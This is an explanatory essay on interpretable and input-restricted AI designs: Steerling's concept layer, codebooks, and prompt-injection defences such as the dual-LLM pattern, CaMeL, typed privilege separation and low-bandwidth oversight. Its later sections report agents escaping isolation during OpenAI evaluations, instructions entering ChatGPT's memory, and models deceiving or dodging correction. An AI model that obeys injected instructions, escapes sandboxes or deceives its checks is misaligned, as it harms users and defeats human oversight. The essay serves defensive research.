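The concept layer shows which concepts raised a token's score. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the largest contributions to one part of Steerling's answer came from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". "Small Number Representations" was also among the top five. These contributions are exact for the last step of the calculation, but they don't explain why the transformer made "Risk and Danger" strong.

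Leakage can also make the names misleading. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To test the names, the company had a language model rate how well each concept's name fits the tokens that the concept promotes most. The average score was 3.77 out of 5.

A user steers Steerling toward a concept by adding that concept's list of numbers to the transformer's hidden states, starting at a chosen layer. Guide Labs tested this with 72 concepts before the final stage of training. A language model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it was written, each from 0 to 2.

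| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the final stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength. The model had not been trained with steering, so Guide Labs added it to the final stage of training. Steering then expressed concepts more strongly than prompting had in the earlier model, but it produced worse writing, and the combined scores were almost equal.

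The release announcement suggests that steering could replace thousands of safety training examples. That would often require suppressing a concept reliably. Steerling can suppress a concept by pushing the hidden states away from it and lowering the scores of the tokens it promotes, but other concepts and the residual can still raise those scores. Better average ratings also do not guarantee that the model never gives a dangerous answer.

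### Why enumeration is still out of reach

Steerling's concept layer comes after all 32 layers of the transformer. By then the transformer has received the full text and done nearly all the computation that determines the next token. In the notation g(q(h(x))) for a coarsening map in a middle layer, the encoder h is the entire transformer, g is a single set of weighted sums, and the residual prevents q from removing anything. Testing g would therefore leave almost all of the model's behavior unexamined.

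Information can also bypass the concept layer as the model writes. For each new block of text, the transformer reads stored results from its own earlier layers, which have never passed through the concept layer. A detail that no concept describes can therefore influence the text many blocks later.

Removing the residual would still leave too many cases to enumerate. The concept strengths can take any value between 0 and 1. Even if the designer rounded them all to 0 or 1, there would be about 10^534 ways to choose 32 of the 33,732 named concepts and 128 of the 101,196 unnamed ones at a single position. There would be about 10^109 ways to choose the named concepts alone.

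A tester can easily calculate how much each named concept raises or lowers the score of each of the roughly 100,000 tokens. The resulting table could reveal a concept that promotes unsuitable words, but it cannot rule out any particular sentence because it describes each concept separately.

### Codebooks and other built-in designs

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys other ways to design language models that are easier to understand. It counts interpretability as built-in if changing a model's interpretable parts directly changes its output. Steerling meets this standard, but enumeration also requires that nothing except those parts can change the output.

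*Codebook features* most closely resemble the coarsening maps used in smaller systems. The model replaces each hidden state with a combination of a few entries from a learned list, the codebook. It learns the entries while learning to predict text, so nobody has to supply labels. Unlike Steerling's concept layer, which has a residual, this replacement can remove information because different hidden states can receive the same entries.

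The number of combinations is still a problem. A model that chose 8 entries from a codebook of 10,000 would have about 2 × 10^27 possible combinations at each position. The entries also lack names, although people can often recognize what they represent. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have tested codebooks only on relatively small language models and a few tasks, so the effect of codebooks on larger models is unknown.

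Other designs make parts of the calculation readable without making the input coarse:

- *Backpack* models give each word several fixed lists of numbers, one for each sense, such as "bank" as a business or a riverside. The output is a weighted sum of these lists, so an engineer can edit one sense. A sum may fail to capture meanings that depend on how words interact.
- *CoCoMix* trains a model to predict concepts found by another network and mixes them into its hidden states. The hidden states remain available, so the concepts add information instead of restricting it.
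- *Mixture-of-experts* models send each input through a few of many small subnetworks. Some versions have hundreds of thousands of subnetworks, each intended for a narrow function, but training may leave many of them underused.
- *Weight-sparse* models have far fewer connections than usual, so researchers can trace small circuits that perform particular tasks. These models run inefficiently on current hardware, lose some capability and are difficult to scale up.

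According to the survey, which covers work up to late 2025, researchers had tried most built-in designs only in small or medium-sized models and had no agreed way to measure interpretability. Common substitutes, such as counting how many parts are active at once, can give good scores even when a single part has several unrelated meanings.

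## Restricted inputs for general-purpose agents

A language model that reads 100,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can receive 100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000 inputs. A full-color screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels can show even more possible images, a number with about 15 million digits. If the model instead receives five fields with ten possible values each, it has only 100,000 possible inputs. At one second per run, a tester could try them all in about 28 hours.

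Frontier agents read long documents, web pages, screens and the output of software tools. A concept layer near the output, as in Steerling-8B, doesn't reduce the number of possible inputs, because the model still reads the full text. The nearest working designs come from computer security, where researchers split an agent into two models to protect it from instructions hidden in emails and web pages. One model reads the text but cannot act, and the other decides what to do without reading it.

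### Keeping the planner away from the text

An ordinary email assistant receives the user's request and the emails as one stream of tokens. If an email contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had written it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models to prevent it. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, such as sending email. A quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. It stores its results in named variables, so the privileged model can write "display the summary" without seeing the summary, and ordinary software fills in the text.

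The privileged model's coarsening map sends every possible email to the same blank input, so there is only one cell. The model's choice of steps therefore can't depend on the email, no matter how persuasive the email is or how the model works internally.

The values in those steps can still be wrong. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and if somebody has tampered with the notes, it may return a different one. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check for this:

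1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs something from a text, the quarantined model supplies it in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy, such as "send email only to trusted addresses". If the policy does not allow the action, the interpreter can block it or ask the user.

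Willison prefers this to training another model to recognize malicious text. A detector that catches 99 percent of attacks is of little use when attackers can keep trying until they find one of the remaining 1 percent. But somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users who are asked for approval too often may start to approve everything.

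### The cost of planning in advance

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a test with 97 everyday tasks in email, messaging, banking and travel, and kept task performance comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop in performance on AssetOpsBench, in which a lead agent delegates industrial maintenance tasks to four specialized agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five language models and 112 tasks. The average loss for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, was 13.4 points.

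Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies, so none of this loss came from blocked actions. Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds that a task needs one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that the planner included in the program. The planner also needs the format of every tool's output in advance, so the researchers added the formats to the tool descriptions.

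Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen need much longer plans. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a complete program without seeing the screen. The program queries a vision model, for example to check whether a cookie banner is visible, and each yes-or-no answer selects a branch. Plans for computer use had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. If each branch is a separate yes-or-no choice, four branches allow 16 paths through the program and 40 allow about a trillion. A person can still read the plan, which averages 213 lines, but can't test every path.

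Without the defense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the tasks in this test. With the defense, the agent solved 31 of those 109 (28 percent) on the first attempt and 62 (57 percent) in at least one of five attempts. Achieving the higher figure in practice would require someone to pick out the successful attempt. The choice of planner affected the results more than the choice of model that looks at the screen, so Foerster and colleagues expect the defense to reduce performance less as planners improve.

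### Letting typed values through

A planner that learns nothing from the text can't do tasks that depend on it, such as fixing a software bug from a bug report. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model pass information to the planner in four forms: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values, and choices from a fixed list. An attacker may be able to influence these values but can't write a sentence in them.

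They built three agents this way:

- A shopping agent's quarantined model turns each product review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner receives the median of each and the number of reviews.
- A scheduling agent's quarantined model turns an email thread into a list of suggested times from a fixed calendar. A description of the meeting goes into a variable that the planner cannot read.
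- A bug-fixing agent's quarantined model turns a bug report into one of 52 categories, one of three levels of difficulty, and a list of suspicious places in the code. It gives each place by file number and line numbers, with one of eight labels for its role.

| Agent | Tasks solved without defense | Tasks solved with defense | Successful injections without defense | Successful injections with defense |
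|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Restricting the inputs did not reduce performance on shopping and scheduling, but the bug fixer solved about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to details in the bug reports that the fixed fields could not express. They also needed considerable testing to find a good set of fields for this agent.

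Restricting the type of a value blocks hidden instructions, but it can still leave too many cases to enumerate. Suppose a code repository has 1,000 files of 500 lines each. A single suspicious place can then take about a billion values, and a report with three places can take about 10^29. One decimal number stored in 64 bits can take about 10^19. To run every case, a tester also has to limit the range of each value and the number of values.

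The guarantee also covers only the text that the designer treats as untrusted. The shopping planner still reads the rest of the product page directly, including a description that the seller may have written. Every planner also reads the user's request, which is free text. Running a planner on all 100,000 combinations of five fields therefore checks its behavior for only one request, and the next user will phrase theirs differently. It may be more practical to check the program that the planner writes, but someone would have to check a new program for every task.

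### False values of the right type

None of these designs ensures that the quarantined model's answers are true. A wrong answer can lead to a harmful action even if the planner handles every possible answer correctly, as encoder errors can in agents that see images. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that emails a month's invoices to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a false "yes" and be sent, but it can't affect the answers about other files.

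Combining several answers can limit the damage. If a product has four honest review scores of 8, 9, 9 and 10 and a fifth, false score of 0, the median is still 9. But if most of the reviews are fake, the median will be false too. Jacob and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this kind of misinformation.

False values also occur without an attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for nearby machines or dates when they could not find the data requested. The lead agent's program had no branch for this case, so it sometimes continued with the wrong data.

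A false answer can also select the wrong branch of a plan. Foerster and colleagues tried to catch false reports about the screen by comparing them with the web page's underlying code and, separately, by asking a second vision model. Both methods missed some cases, and broader versions interfered too much with normal tasks. The attacker still can't add a step to the plan, but may cause harm by getting the agent to take a planned step in the wrong situation.

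Branches can reveal private information too. Dongol (2026) studied this in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, using the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. The method compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if outsiders can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent. Suppose an assistant's job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that tricks it into sending the calendar reveals nothing new, because a genuine meeting request would also have obtained the calendar. If the email also gets it to send a password reset code, the assistant is insecure.

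For two-model agents with tags like CaMeL's, Dongol proved security against every behavior that the mathematical model allows, provided that outsiders can't see which requests the system refuses. The proof fails if the plan branches on an untrusted answer. The quarantined model's "yes" or "no" can depend on private data it received with the question, so an outsider who can tell which branch ran learns one bit of that data.

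Another of Dongol's proofs covers a simpler defense. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could use. This protects any plan if each hidden instruction triggers only one action, the time at which the model follows the instruction does not depend on secrets, and outsiders see the content and order of messages but not their timing. However, an agent that can no longer send email can't reply to the message it has just read. A system that refuses every action also counts as secure, so designers have to test usefulness separately.

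These proofs are about 31,600 lines long and cover small example agents that follow a plan. They do not apply to agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with.

### Use in products

Companies have adopted parts of these designs. In Google's Chrome browser, the main planning model still reads web pages, which Google acknowledges makes it inherently vulnerable to hidden instructions. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, can veto the planner's actions. Google says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it. Only the critic's input is restricted. According to Google, it analyzes only metadata about a proposed action and compares it with the user's goal. If the right purchase and the wrong one produce the same metadata, the critic cannot distinguish them.

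Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, goes further toward tracking where information comes from. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES, which labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The labels follow the content through each tool (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

In the research version, the planner chooses one step at a time, and untrusted results stay hidden from it. Foerster and colleagues found that this design worked about as well as CaMeL on computer tasks but used far more computation. It processed about 30 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, whereas CaMeL processed about twice as many.

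Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include several of CaMeL's designers, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and limiting what those agents can do. In their strictest pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a few predefined actions, such as showing a customer the link to their last order, and never reads the results.

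### An overseer who sees only small questions

An older proposal restricts the inputs of the people who train an AI system. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a method called iterated amplification. A human overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the overseer combines the answers. A new model learns to imitate the whole process, and the next round starts with this better model.

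The overseer's judgment is a weak point because a long, cleverly written text might mislead a person as well as a machine. One version of the proposal therefore uses a *low-bandwidth overseer*, who sees only questions small enough that people can check in advance how the overseer would respond to each one. Saunders (2018) discusses this version in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* but warns that the post is a second-hand summary of Christiano's views.

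Such questions have to be very short. There are about a million possible 20-bit questions, and a person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost nine years to go through them all. Going through all 30-bit questions would take about 9,000 years. A question made of four words from a list of 1,000 contains about 40 bits.

People would then have to divide every task into pieces of this size. Some tasks are done worse when nobody sees the whole. For example, Christiano has accepted that an overseer who sees only fragments of a sentence will translate it less well. Splitting a task can also change its goal. "What does the user want me to do?" might become "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" A system that answers both will pursue its own estimate of the user's values, which may be wrong, instead of staying open to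 correction.

Checking each question separately can also miss harmful results, because small answers that are each acceptable can be harmful when combined. There is a similar gap between checking single decisions and checking the closed loop. A tester would also have to check the rules for splitting questions and combining answers.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Restricting an agent's inputs makes its behavior easier to predict, but people usually want guarantees about the consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a framework for such guarantees with three parts:

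- A *world model* describes how the agent's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the agent meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The collision avoidance proofs of Bak and Tran fit this description on a small scale, with their backward search as the verifier. With two aircraft, the input is only a few numbers and the laws of motion are simple, so all three parts are manageable.

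The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Julian and Kochenderfer's safety proof, for instance, no longer held once pilots could respond late. For an agent that sends emails or writes software, the model would have to include the delays and reactions of everyone who receives its work, and nobody has equations for those.

Dalrymple and colleagues let the world model be as coarse as the specification and the agent's use permit, and they recommend over-approximation where possible. A designer can also use several world models instead of relying on one. But a model can include an effect only if somebody thinks of it, and if the model allows for anything people might do after receiving an email, the agent probably could not send any.

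Specifying what an agent may do is a separate difficulty. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with phone apps. An app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's purpose changes with each request, which people write in ordinary language. The system therefore has to turn each request into a precise policy, and that policy may not match what the user meant even if it is enforced correctly. Christodorescu and colleagues want formal verification to accompany this translation, which they regard as an open research problem.

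The paper's own proposal is narrower than Guaranteed Safe AI. It treats the model as untrusted and checks actions as they leave the agent, for instance when the agent opens a file or contacts a website. A designer can enforce "never send this file outside the company" without modeling what would happen if the file got out. Rules about longer-term consequences, such as "do not damage the company's reputation", still require a world model.

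### Can a few bits be enough?

Restricted inputs could scale up because a decision may need far less information than the work behind it. Suppose a company uses a powerful model to handle refunds. The model reads a long complaint, looks at photographs and checks the customer's orders, then fills in five fields, such as the reason for the complaint and the price range, each with ten possible values. A fixed table with 100,000 rows assigns each combination of values to "refund", "refuse" or "ask a person". A tester can check every row, and the company can replace the model with a more capable one without rechecking the table.

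This design can guarantee that the system follows rules about its actions, even if the model fills in the fields wrongly. If no row allows an automatic refund above $500, no error or deception by the model can produce one. The design can't guarantee rules that depend on facts about the world, such as "refund only broken products", because the model can record a working product as broken and the table will then allow the refund. A powerful model can therefore still do harm, but only through actions that the table permits.

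The shopping and scheduling agents of Jacob and colleagues support the view that some jobs need little detail, as do the controllers that keep an unstable machine steady with one or two bits per step. All of these have a clear goal stated beforehand. The bug-fixing agent's losses suggest that the approach works less well when the useful details vary from case to case. Designers can add fields for the details that matter, but every new field multiplies the number of cases, and leaving one out may create mixed cells.

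Open-ended work also needs detailed outputs. An agent that writes a legal brief or a computer program can't choose it from a table of possible outputs. Even if the designer restricts what the agent reads, a tester still faces an enormous number of possible texts, and few of the qualities that make a brief good have precise definitions.

A narrow interface can let through a lot of information over time. A message with 100,000 possible values carries about 17 bits, enough for two characters of text. If the planner remembers 1,000 such messages, it has received about 17,000 bits, or roughly 350 words. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason. A tester would also face 10^5,000 possible histories of 1,000 messages.

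Stored text can reopen the channel more directly. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let instructions from an untrusted document enter the app's long-term memory, where they affected later conversations. They recommend protecting such storage from outside content as strictly as the rest of the trusted system. Agents may also find ways around the interface. The same paper reports that during internal evaluations, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

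When several agents work together, one agent's data can become another's instructions. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a lead agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then included a summary of it in a request to a messaging agent. CaMeL protected each agent individually, but the messaging agent treated everything in the request as coming from its user, including text that the other two had kept away from their planners.

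Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate places for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, hidden instructions succeeded in 12.9 percent of trials without a defense, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the new rules lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The interpreter can still miss some indirect dependencies between values, so the software does not yet fully provide the guarantee.

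Competition affects whether anyone will accept such losses. Christiano argues that a safe system must be about as capable and efficient as the unsafe alternatives, or competitive pressure will favor them. A company that would lose 13 percentage points of task success may decide to rely instead on a model that usually ignores hidden instructions. GPT-5.5 resisted every hidden instruction in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, even without CaMeL, although they caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

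Restricted designs can also save labor, which success rates don't measure. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* reports that tracking information can reduce how often an agent needs a person's approval. An agent that completes fewer tasks but can safely work alone may be worth more than one that needs supervision. This advantage is greatest for routine work with clear rules, where designers can also most easily specify the few facts the agent needs.
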